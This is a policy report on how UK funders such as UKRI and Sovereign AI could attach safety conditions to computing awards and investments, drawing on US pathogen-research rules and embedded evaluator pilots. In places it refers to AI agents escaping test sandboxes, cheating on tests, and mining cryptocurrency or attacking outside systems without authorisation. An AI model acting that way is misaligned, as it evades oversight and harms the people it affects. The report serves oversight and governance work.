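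Funders can also release GPU-hours in stages. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers* describes a scheme for awards of up to 150,000 GPU-hours in which newcomers spend the first month on trial and receive the full award only after showing that their project is feasible and scalable, for example by using 10,000 GPU-hours. In another scheme, a project that has used over 90 per cent of its hours can ask UKRI for half as much again, subject to a new subsidy check. Neither check concerns safety, but these schemes suggest that officials can release computing time in parts and review a project before releasing more. If funders added a safety check, a developer that failed it would lose the hours not yet released.

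The funder can require tests on checkpoints between stages. The agreement needs to name the tests, the compute allowed for each and the person who runs them, or the developer could pick easy tests. For the reasons given earlier, a good result proves less than a bad one, so the funder should use these tests mainly to decide when to stop.

Security rules would cover who can copy the weights and where the copies go. The university allows work on the machine only up to OFFICIAL, the lowest of the government's three security classifications, and leaves users to apply any extra controls that sensitive material needs. If a checkpoint turned out to be very good at hacking, the funder might want the weights moved to a more secure machine, so the parties should settle in advance who would pay for that.

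Monitoring is harder to write into a contract, because the operator can count chips and watch outside connections but can't see what a model is learning. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Acceptable Use Policy* forbids unapproved cryptocurrency mining and work outside the scope of the award, so an agent that mined cryptocurrency on its own initiative would put its developer in breach. The university's terms make users responsible for everything done under their accounts, with or without their permission, and for the cost of any claim that outsiders bring against the university as a result. A start-up whose agents attacked a company from Isambard-AI could therefore owe far more than its award was worth and might be unable to pay, so the funder could require it to carry insurance.

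The last resort is suspension, which the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing expects to use while it investigates a serious breach. The university doesn't back up users' data and tells them to keep their own copies, so a suspended developer would probably have a recent checkpoint elsewhere. It would lose time and free computing hours, but with that checkpoint it could carry on training the model on rented chips.

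### An illustration: releasing a million GPU-hours in stages

The table shows one way to release the million GPU-hours for Alder, the imaginary start-up whose agents find and repair weaknesses in software. UKRI makes each decision because, unlike Sovereign AI, it owns no shares in Alder. The figures are illustrative, and no funder has adopted this scheme.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Evidence required before release | Decision-maker | Result of failure |
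|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 15,000 | Questionnaire; design of the sandbox; names of two people who can stop the run | UKRI official, after a check by AISI | No hours, but Alder may apply again |
| Early training | 285,000 | Forecast of abilities from the pilot; results of an existing agent's attempt to break out of the sandbox | UKRI panel, with AISI's written advice | 60 days to fix the fault, after which another applicant gets the hours |
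| Main training | 400,000 | Hacking and cheating tests on two checkpoints; a list of incidents | UKRI panel, with AISI's written advice | Training stops until safeguards agreed in advance are working |
| Completion | 300,000 | Repeat tests; access to the model for AISI; a plan for storing and releasing the weights | UKRI panel, with AISI's written advice | Alder loses the remaining hours and must repay the value of those it has used |

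If Alder runs 256 chips day and night, the pilot takes two and a half days and the later stages take about 46, 65 and 49 days. During a week's wait for a decision, Alder would leave 43,000 GPU-hours unused, but the queue is so long that the operator could lend the chips to someone else. The delay would therefore mostly hurt Alder, so in fairness the panel should have a deadline of perhaps ten working days. If the panel misses it, Alder should get a small extra allowance to keep going, not automatic approval.

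The scheme is weakest near the end, when Alder has used 700,000 hours and has its own copy of the latest checkpoint. At £4 per GPU-hour, it could refuse the final tests and buy the remaining 300,000 hours for £1.2 million. A company with a valuable product might well do that. Having to repay the cost of the hours already used would add £2.8 million, making refusal much less attractive. The agreement should also apply the duties on access, incidents and release to any model trained with public hours, wherever Alder finishes training it.

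English law limits the penalties that a funding agreement can impose. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that judges should refuse to enforce a penalty for breach that is out of all proportion to the other side's legitimate interest. Requiring a developer to repay the market price of its computing time would almost certainly pass that test. A £50 million fine on a £4 million award would be much harder to defend, even though the funder has a strong interest in preventing a disaster.

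### Shares

An investor has the most power before it pays. Sovereign AI could set a condition precedent, refusing to complete a share purchase until the company's board had adopted written rules for stopping a training run.

Once the fund has handed over the money, it must rely on the company's promises. A warranty is a statement of fact that the company guarantees, for instance that none of its agents has entered an outside system without permission. If the statement is false, the investor can usually claim the difference between what the shares are worth and what they would have been worth had it been true. This is a poor measure of danger, because a start-up that concealed an alarming hacking test might have more valuable shares than the fund supposed, and would then owe the fund nothing. A right to sell the shares back would usually be of little use, because a young company rarely has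 the cash, or the profits that company law normally requires for a buyback. It would be more effective to invest £2 million of Alder's £5 million at the start and £3 million after a satisfactory assessment, though a founder with other offers might refuse.

Information rights usually entitle an investor to accounts and budgets. The fund could add test results, prompt incident reports and notice of large training runs. It could also ask for a board observer, who attends meetings and reads the papers but has no vote. An observer might hear about a risky plan months before anyone else in government. But board papers are confidential, so the agreement would have to let the observer pass safety information to AISI. A director could vote, but would owe legal duties to the company, not the fund.

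Consent rights are stronger. They prevent a company from taking certain decisions, typically issuing shares or selling the business, without its investors' approval. The fund could add publishing a model's weights or connecting self-learning agents to the internet to the list. If it heard of a breach in time, it could ask a court for an injunction. But investors often hold these rights jointly and exercise them by majority, so a small shareholder can be outvoted.

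These rights also tend to disappear as a company grows. Suppose the fund's £5 million buys 10 per cent of Alder, and each later funding round creates new shares amounting to a fifth of the enlarged company. If the fund buys none of them, its stake falls to 8 per cent, then 6.4, 5.1 and 4.1. A right to an observer that requires a 5 per cent holding would end with the fourth round, when Alder could afford its largest training run. New investors may also insist on replacing the whole shareholders' agreement, whatever percentage the fund still owns.

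The fund could avoid this by putting the safety terms in a separate contract with the company that can't be changed without the fund's signature. It could also ask for a special share with fixed rights, like those the government holds in BAE Systems and Rolls-Royce to limit foreign control. Either would be unusual for a start-up, and other investors might pay less for their shares. A separate contract limited to test results, incidents and access for AISI would probably deter few investors. Such a contract may be the only kind of right that lasts at Ineffable Intelligence, where the state's stake is already tiny.

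### Grants

A funder can pay a grant in instalments as the recipient reaches agreed milestones. Sovereign AI's grants pay for datasets and automated laboratories, so the danger often comes from how other people later use them. The funder of a biological dataset could hold back the last payment until a specialist had checked the data for information that would help someone make a pathogen.

The UKRI terms contain most of the clauses needed to set and enforce safety conditions. They cover research organisations and not start-ups, but a funder could copy the relevant clauses into an agreement with a company. If a project raises national security concerns, the recipient must agree protective measures with UKRI before the start date and put them in place before they are needed. UKRI can consult technical experts across government and tighten the monitoring after a progress report. If the recipient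 breaks the conditions, UKRI can suspend the grant, end it or demand the money back. Recipients must also tell UKRI immediately about serious workplace accidents, and an added sentence could extend that duty to cases where an AI agent escapes from a test.

Innovate UK, the part of UKRI that funds businesses, uses different terms. UKRI's *Meeting terms and conditions for funding* tells Innovate UK grant holders to take questions to their monitoring officer. That officer could also collect safety evidence at each milestone, but an officer trained to check budgets would need help judging it.

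Some public bodies can end an award immediately. The Hartree Centre (2026), a public computing centre in Cheshire, may do so if it cannot do its share of a project because the recipient has not done its own. For most small companies, losing the next payment is a more credible threat than a demand for repayment, because a start-up that has spent its grant on salaries may have nothing left to return.

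### Models with published weights

If a developer plans to publish a model's weights, the important condition is a review before release. The developer would give the reviewer the final weights and perhaps 30 days to test them, both unmodified and after further training intended to remove the safeguards. The reviewer could approve publication, ask for changes or recommend that the developer offer the model only through a service it controls. A short form would be enough for most projects on the government's open-source scheme.

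The present terms require developers to make results from Isambard-AI freely available. A developer could reasonably read this as an instruction to publish its model's weights, so the funder needs an exception for models that fail the safety review.

A developer that broke the conditions would lose future support and might have to repay the value of the award, but no payment would recover weights that had already left the machine, so the conditions need physical as well as legal safeguards. The University of Bristol can already halt data transfers from the machine when it needs to protect its legitimate interests, the system or other users. The funder could have the university keep the final weights on the machine until the review was over, with any backups in encrypted storage that the developer couldn't open alone. This would be intrusive, and hard to justify unless the model had a serious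 chance of helping someone commit mass violence or a major cyberattack.

### Powers outside the contract

Ministers have one strong power over AI companies that does not depend on an agreement with them. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, anyone acquiring more than 25 per cent of a company in certain sensitive fields, including some kinds of AI, must get the government's approval first. Ministers can also examine smaller deals that give the buyer real influence over a company, and purchases of assets such as software. They can block a deal, impose conditions or order the parties to undo it. A buyer who completes a deal without the required approval risks up to five years in prison, or a fine of up to £10 million or 5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

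Parliament designed the Act to deal with dangerous owners, and a minister can use it only when someone gains control of a company or an asset. If Alder trains a dangerous agent but the company's ownership doesn't change, the minister has no deal to examine. If a foreign company then buys Alder, the minister can restrict who sees the weights, but only to address a risk that arises from the purchase. An order requiring Alder to test its agents to protect the public, whoever owned the company, would be hard to fit within the Act. Most of the fund's own minority stakes will be too small to need approval.

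Other laws have similar gaps. Export controls can stop a developer from sending sensitive technology abroad, but not from training a model in the UK. Offences under the Computer Misuse Act 1990 depend largely on what a person knew or intended, so a developer whose agents unexpectedly broke into a hospital's computers might not have committed an offence. Ministers could use these powers after a foreign takeover or a deliberate attack, but they would have to rely on the contract if a British company was careless in an ordinary training run.

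### The fund as shareholder and judge

Sovereign AI knows its companies and controls their awards, so it could act quickly on an assessment, but it also profits when they succeed. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. By that standard, Sovereign AI could not assess any company in its portfolio, and its sister investor, the British Business Bank, could not assess Ineffable.

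MPs have also asked about personal conflicts of interest. After the fund appointed Suzanne Ashman as its managing partner, an MP asked in a written question how ministers had ensured that the appointment was based on merit rather than "personal or political connections". The question mentioned links with former senior political figures but did not name them. Narayan replied on 22 May that the process had taken three months and five stages, with more than 60 candidates, according to Parallel Parliament. A further question about the process was answered on 5 June (UK Parliament, 2026).

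The fund replied in Sovereign AI's *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026) that ministers took no part in the recruitment, and that Ashman stays out of decisions that might involve a real or perceived conflict with her personal or financial interests. The department's most senior civil servant agreed the arrangements. None of these records contains an allegation that an investment decision was improper. But the fund's statement doesn't list the interests or companies concerned, so an outsider cannot check whether she stepped aside from a particular award. A public list of her recusals would make that check possible.

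A recusal deals with one person's interests but not the fund's. When Ashman steps aside, the colleague who replaces her still works for a shareholder in the company. Someone outside the fund therefore has to make the safety decision.

### AISI and the regulators

AISI is the obvious choice to enforce the conditions, since it has the specialists and owns no shares in developers. It has still had to manage personal conflicts of interest. Its first chair, Ian Hogarth, was a partner at the venture capital firm Plural and agreed safeguards with the department when he took the job.

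The number of awards AISI can assess depends on how thorough each assessment has to be. If one specialist spent four weeks on each of ten large awards a year, AISI would need less than one extra full-time post. Sovereign AI received about 200 applications in roughly three months, and assessing each of those as thoroughly would occupy about 18 people for a year. AISI should therefore assess only the awards that a short screening picks out, and the funder should pay for the extra staff.

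Keeping AISI independent of the fund is harder. Both answer to the same government, and Narayan has responsibilities in both departments concerned. An AISI official who advised against funding a national champion could come under pressure to change that advice. If AISI had to publish a summary of its advice, and UKRI had to publish its reasons for overruling it, ministers would find it harder to pressure either body privately.

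Parliament has not created a regulator for AI training, and the existing regulators know only parts of the subject. The Information Commissioner could advise on personal data in a training set, and the medicines regulator on a diagnostic tool. Neither has much experience of judging whether an AI agent can escape the isolated computing environment it runs in.

### Outside evaluators

The other possibility is to hire specialists from outside government. Apollo Research, an evaluator, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident. It wanted evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. In October and November 2026, the two leading American developers began to allow versions of this. A British funder could copy some parts of their agreements but should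 avoid others.

Anthropic was the first developer to host outside evaluators in its offices. Six people from METR moved in in October, with company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can require redactions.

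Two reports that METR published in November showed how this worked in practice. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR was therefore free to disagree publicly with its host on an important point.

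The other report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was less encouraging. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help rival developers. METR had the right to disclose the removals, and listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know how much is missing but have to take METR's judgement largely on trust.

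OpenAI signed up four evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes terms that let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

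Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought they got less access than Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than the promised "employee level" access. Even so, METR's part of the pilot would suit a public award well, because it covers roughly what a funder would want to know about Alder. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of trial-and-error training so far, sampling checkpoints and the records of OpenAI's monitors.

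Both developers chose their own evaluators, which worried experts who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). Reuters also reported that both had sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish, despite publicly endorsing editorial independence. Anthropic also pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, though it admits that pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, which turned it down.

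A British funder could avoid much of this. AISI could choose the evaluator and the funder could pay it, so the developer would control neither the choice nor the payment. The evaluator would give its full report to AISI and the UKRI panel, and the developer could ask for redactions only in the published version. Trade secrets would therefore not be a reason to withhold evidence from the people making the decision. The developer would still face some risk of leaks. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys this year and later probed its public systems, though it believes they got nothing sensitive. The funder would have to check an evaluator's security before sending it to work with a start-up.

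Suitable evaluators are scarce, and the right one depends on the model. For Potential Sciences, the chemistry company, a specialist in chemical weapons would be more useful than an expert on deceptive agents. Developers also worry that evaluators will pass secrets to competitors, and Reuters reported talks about barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for cooling-off periods. Such rules make sense for two rivals in San Francisco, but a funder that applied them to dozens of small recipients could run short of evaluators.

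Cost also limits how often a funder can do this. Apollo's six people working for four months is two person-years of work. At £200,000 a year per specialist, including overheads, that is £400,000, a tenth of the value of Alder's computing time. Ten such reviews a year would cost £4 million and occupy 20 specialists, so neither AISI nor anyone else could review every award this way.

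## What happened when other public funders attached safety conditions

British funders already review some projects for risk before paying for them, as UK Export Finance did with a gas project in Mozambique, but none has yet released computing time in stages as developers pass safety tests. Supporters expect such conditions to reduce risk, while opponents expect them to delay good work or drive it elsewhere. The best evidence on both claims comes from US virus research, where the government has since 2014 restricted its funding of experiments that could make viruses more contagious or deadlier. Auditors have examined some of the results.

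### The pause of 2014 to 2017

Gain-of-function experiments give a microbe a new or stronger ability. In 2012 two teams published ways of making bird flu spread between mammals. In 2014 staff at one federal laboratory sent colleagues live anthrax that they believed was dead, and researchers at another found forgotten vials of smallpox. On 17 October that year the White House stopped paying for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, set out the terms in its *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects*. The head of a funding agency could exempt work that public health or national security urgently required.

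NIH's first letters stopped more work than the government intended. KBIA (2014) reported that one flu researcher, Stacey Schultz-Cherry, had to halt projects that included tracking viruses already in circulation. A MERS researcher called it potentially the worst possible time for a pause, because new cases were still appearing. In November an NIH official told the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, that the pause was never meant to cover routine tracking. The meeting's minutes (NSABB, 2014) record that NIH had sent clarifications to everyone who received the original letters. A coronavirus researcher told the same meeting that the pause affected only a few laboratories, but affected them severely.

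The pause eventually stopped 21 projects. NIH director Francis Collins explained in Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* that the agency exempted ten of them case by case. He thought the other 11 were "probably obsolete" by the end, according to *Science*, as quoted in Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*. At least two of the stopped projects resumed in 2018, but opponents of conditions can fairly cite the pause as a case in which researchers lost years of work because of a safety measure.

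But little of that time went on assessing individual projects, because the laboratories were mostly waiting for officials to write the rules. Officials first expected the process to take about a year, but it took three years and two months. The advisory board needed 19 months to make its recommendations, and the government needed another 19 to act on them. A British funder could avoid most of this delay by writing its conditions first and applying them from the next funding round, so that no training run has to stop halfway while officials decide on them.

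### Three reviews in five years

In December 2017 the US health department replaced the pause with a review before funding. Agencies such as NIH had to identify any proposal "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use a virus made more likely to cause a pandemic. A group of officials from across the department then weighed the risks and benefits, asked whether a safer method would answer the same question, and considered whether the laboratory could do the work safely. The agency did not have to follow the group's recommendation.

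*Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, examined this system. By September 2022 the group had reviewed three proposals, all for influenza research. The 2014 pause had stopped two of them, and the group cleared both in 2018, within about a year of starting work. NIH attached extra reporting requirements to them. The group judged the third acceptable with further precautions, but NIH funded it only after the researchers had switched to methods that did not involve an enhanced virus.

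The third proposal is the clearest case of a funding condition making a project safer, and the project still received funding. The group recommended refusing none of the three proposals. Three reviews in almost five years is also a very light burden on a country's virologists. The advisory board had predicted that few studies would need review. Its working group concluded in NSABB (2016) that only a small subset of gain-of-function studies needed extra oversight.

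The number may also have been low because the funding agency did not refer everything it should have. GAO found that nobody had defined "reasonably anticipated". One expert told GAO that some people would read it as "more likely than not" and others as "certain". The reviewers could examine only what the agency sent them, usually after it had decided that it liked the proposal. GAO also could not judge whether the reviewers had the right expertise, because the department kept the group's membership secret, partly to protect officials from threats.

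The best-known proposal that the group never saw came from EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit that studied bat coronaviruses with partners in China. NIH decided that the viruses were outside the rule because nobody had shown that they infected humans. The health department's inspector general confirmed in *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* that NIH did not refer the work for outside review, and found weaknesses in how both organisations monitored it. NIH has said that the viruses studied under the grant were too distantly related to the COVID-19 virus to have caused the pandemic, although many people have linked the grant to its origin.

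NIH's actions after it made the grant are more instructive for an AI funder. When EcoHealth reported that it had built hybrid viruses, NIH added a condition that work on them had to stop if they grew faster than the natural ones by more than a set amount. A funder might set very similar capability thresholds for a model's checkpoints. In October 2021 NIH told Congress that EcoHealth had failed to report a relevant result promptly. EcoHealth replied that it had reported the result in 2018. Whoever is right, the stopping rule depended on EcoHealth reporting its own results and on an official reading the reports in time. UKRI would face the same problem if it asked Alder for test results without giving anyone the job of following up.

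### The second halt

In May 2024 the White House published a stricter policy, due to take effect a year later, that combined the pathogen reviews with older rules on research that others could misuse. The new administration then began reviewing rules that had not yet taken effect, and the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* described the uncertainty over whether this one would ever apply. The policy never took effect. On 5 May 2025, a day before the start date, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and gave officials 120 days to replace the policy.

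In June, NIH gave researchers 13 days to report any affected work that it had not already identified, according to Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*. The replacement policy arrived on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. Even then, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept every flagged project on hold until the agency had issued guidance and the government had set up a new review body. The guidance was due in mid-November, but an announcement of its release is hard to find. Some researchers have therefore waited at least 14 months, and perhaps more than 18, for a procedure that did not exist when the government stopped their work, a mistake the government had also made in 2014.

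The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is much tougher than the 2017 framework. It bars federal agencies from funding any dangerous gain-of-function work. For borderline projects, the scientist and the university must assess the risks and write a plan to reduce them, and an independent body should give its recommendation within 90 days, or 30 if the case is urgent. If an experiment unexpectedly produces something dangerous, the scientist must stop and report it within 24 hours. A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose its current funding and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years.

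Every applicant for US federal life sciences funding must state in writing whether the work falls within the rules, and the independent body may audit up to a quarter of those who answer no. Sovereign AI or UKRI could copy this at little cost. A short screening form for AI awards would have the same weakness as the American one, because a careless developer whose work is covered could still tick "no". If officials checked even ten of those answers a year and withdrew the award from any company that had answered falsely, applicants would have a reason to answer carefully.

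Scientists disagree about how the policy will work. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology predicted that it would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks. In Reardon's (2026) *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter controls, thought officials could apply the policy in ways that ranged from "too permissive to too restrictive". These are forecasts, and it is too early to measure the results.

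The policy would not stop a company from training an AI model to design viruses, because the prohibition doesn't cover purely computational research unless it involves a listed foreign country, institution or person. The rules apply once somebody proposes to make the organism the model designed. American biosecurity policy is therefore not a direct precedent for assessing a training run, even in biology.

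### Why nobody can measure the benefit

Comparing accidents before and after these conditions took effect would help show whether they reduced risk. During the first pause, the government paid a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, to estimate the danger. The working group of the advisory board, NSABB, admired the work, but NSABB said there was too little data on how likely accidents were and how much harm they would do. Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist who had done some of the most controversial experiments, pointed out at a meeting that there was no recorded case of anyone catching one of the relevant viruses in a laboratory. If the recorded number of infections was zero before the rules, no later count could show an improvement. Tom Inglesby, a public health expert at the same meeting, thought that better records of accidents were needed before anyone could state the baseline risk.

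The harm from delay is almost as hard to measure, because it depends on what the delayed research would have achieved. GAO reviewed the subject again in 2026, and CIDRAP's *GAO calls for greater transparency on high-risk pathogen research* reports that experts still disagree about whether such experiments have helped produce any vaccine or treatment. The health department doesn't routinely publish the outcomes of its risk reviews or the total number of risky projects it supports. GAO found that some department officials would support sharing more.

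An AI funder could collect better evidence. AI agents escape from test environments and cheat on tests often enough for the incidents to be counted. If UKRI recorded every such incident among its award holders, and published the figures along with the number of days each safety review took, it would have useful evidence within two or three years. It would need to start with the first award, because American officials are still arguing about a programme that began without such records.

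### Privately funded work

The American rules have always been tied to public funding. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) explains that they mostly do not cover privately funded research. The main exception is a law that covers any laboratory holding listed pathogens or toxins. The list can omit new dangers. According to GAO, it did not cover a hybrid of two strains of the COVID-19 virus that researchers at Boston University made in 2022.

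Nobody knows whether scientists moved risky work to private funding to avoid the rules. White House officials could not tell GAO how much of this research is privately funded. They had aimed the 2017 framework at federal grants because they believed those grants paid for most of the research. At least one scientist, Fouchier, waited three years rather than do without American money, even though he worked in Rotterdam. When the pause ended, he told Scientific American that he hoped to resubmit his proposals.

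Displacement is a bigger risk for AI awards than it was for pathogen research, because virologists depend heavily on governments while a company like Ineffable Intelligence can turn to private investors. The exception is companies like Alder that have no alternative to public support.

The US government has been slow to address privately funded research. The 2025 order called for a strategy on it within 180 days. The July 2026 policy, issued more than 14 months after the order, left the matter to a working group and acknowledged that stopping all such research would take a new law. In the meantime, the policy extends the condition from the project to the institution, so a university that takes any federal life sciences money must also check its research funded from other sources and report the risky part once a year. Sovereign AI could similarly require recipients to report all their large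 training runs, including those on rented chips. That would cover a company that trained a harmless model on Isambard-AI and a dangerous one elsewhere, but not a company that never applied for public support.

### A funding condition that became a standard

A much older American rule has a better record. In the early 1970s scientists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, and some were worried enough to halt certain experiments voluntarily. In 1976 NIH published safety guidelines for this work and made them a condition of its grants, which they still are (NIH 2026). Institutions that accept the grants must have a biosafety committee and report serious accidents, within 30 days in most cases and immediately in the worst.

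NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) credits the guidelines with establishing the safety framework for much of today's research. NIH is not a neutral judge of its own guidelines, but other evidence supports the claim. In 1977 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the guidelines binding on every laboratory within its boundaries, whoever paid for the work. Biogen, one of the first biotechnology companies, opened a laboratory there a few years later, and Cambridge became one of the world's largest biotechnology centres. Harvard and MIT explain most of that success, but it is still evidence against the view that safety rules drive young companies out of a city.

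The guidelines probably lasted because NIH kept changing them. The first version banned several kinds of experiment, but NIH relaxed most of the restrictions within a few years as the early fears began to look exaggerated. NIH's latest draft, open for comment until October 2026, would extend the rules to all biological hazards while cutting paperwork for low-risk research. A funder that is unsure how dangerous AI training is could likewise start with strict terms and loosen them when the evidence supports it.

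AI assessors, however, have no equivalent of the tables that biosafety committees use to look up a microbe's risk group and match it to a type of laboratory.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists routinely order custom DNA from commercial suppliers, who could unknowingly send someone the parts of a dangerous virus. Many suppliers voluntarily check the sequence and the customer. In 2024 the White House decided that, as a condition of federal research funding, scientists would have to buy only from suppliers that made these checks, starting in spring 2025. The rule put no direct duty on suppliers, but a company that refused to screen orders would lose some of its best customers.

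The need for the federal screening condition was fairly clear. In an experiment published in 2024, MIT researchers ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. The experiment tested screening before the condition applied, so it provides a baseline but doesn't show whether the condition worked.

There has been no comparable test since, because the rule had little time to operate. The executive order of May 2025 required officials to revise or replace it within 90 days and to add a means of enforcement, according to Mondaq's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research Trump EO Tracker*. That deadline, in early August 2025, passed without a replacement. The July 2026 policy on pathogens does not list the screening rule among the policies it replaces, so the rule's status remains unsettled. Britain's own screening guidance, issued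 in October 2024, is voluntary.

Using a funder's customers to influence suppliers would transfer well to Sovereign AI's credits for commercial cloud computing. The fund could let companies spend the credits only with providers that check who their customers are, watch for agents attacking outside systems, and tell AISI when they find one. Providers would have to do this to win the business, and they might well apply the same checks to their privately funded customers, since running two sets of checks costs more than running one.

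### Public AI programmes in Europe and the United States

The nearest AI precedents are more recent and mostly concern ethics, security and lawful use. Applicants to Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme of about €95 billion, must complete an ethics self-assessment. Experts screen the answers, examine serious cases in more depth, and can have requirements written into the grant agreement. The European Commission can reject or end a project on ethical grounds. The AI questions cover issues such as discrimination and human oversight. A separate security check covers possible misuse of the results, and an applicant planning to train a model with dangerous abilities would most naturally have to disclose it in that check.

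Horizon Europe's rules allow up to eight months between the application deadline and the signing of a grant. Most of that time goes on judging the science and preparing contracts, so the eight months are poor evidence that ethics review is slow. But a start-up used to three-day deals would find the whole process far too slow, so a British funder that adopted Horizon Europe's ethics questions should set a shorter timetable.

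Europe also gives start-ups time on public supercomputers through centres called AI Factories. The EU regulation behind them aims at "trustworthy" and ethical AI. In an earlier competition, the Large AI Grand Challenge, four companies each won two million GPU-hours, twice the largest Sovereign AI award, though on older chips. The winners had to release their models for non-commercial use or publish their findings. This condition promoted openness, but it could conflict with safety if a model turned out to be dangerous.

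In Europe, the safety duty for the largest models comes from legislation rather than from the terms of an award. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP, which may be before training finishes. It must then assess and reduce the model's serious risks, whoever paid for the computing time. A British funder has no such law to rely on, so it can impose these duties only through its award agreement.

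The United States began a pilot of its National AI Research Resource in January 2024, giving researchers computing time and data from public bodies and technology companies. Its first call favoured projects on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Favouring safety research, like Sovereign AI's interest in assurance companies, is different from assessing the danger of every model trained on the computers. Recipients also accept the usage rules of whoever supplies the computers. A 2023 bill to make the programme permanent would have required the operator to review applications for safety, privacy, ethics and civil rights, but that Congress did not pass it.

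Figures linking any of these programmes to fewer dangerous models, or to applicants giving up, are hard to find. The programmes are useful to Britain mainly because they show that public funders can ask thousands of applicants, including small companies, questions about AI.

### British rules on research that others could misuse

In 2005 two British research councils, the Medical Research Council and the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council, agreed a joint policy on the misuse of research with the Wellcome Trust, a charity. Applicants have to consider whether someone could use their work to cause harm, and reviewers can flag a proposal that worries them. The three funders updated their position in 2015. Their main concern was biology, so the policy fits a dataset of pathogen genomes much better than an AI model that learns to break into computers.

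It is hard to find out how many proposals the reviewers have flagged, or what happened to them, so the policy's effect on risk is unknown. Experience with the policy suggests that the question places little burden on applicants, since British biologists have had to answer it for 20 years and there is no obvious sign that many have left as a result. But university researchers usually have an ethics committee to help them answer, which a start-up with eight employees would lack.

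Both councils have been part of UKRI since 2018. UKRI could add their narrower question about misuse to the ethics criterion in its open call for computing time. It could then send any worrying answers to AISI, whose specialists know far more about hacking agents than a panel of biologists does.
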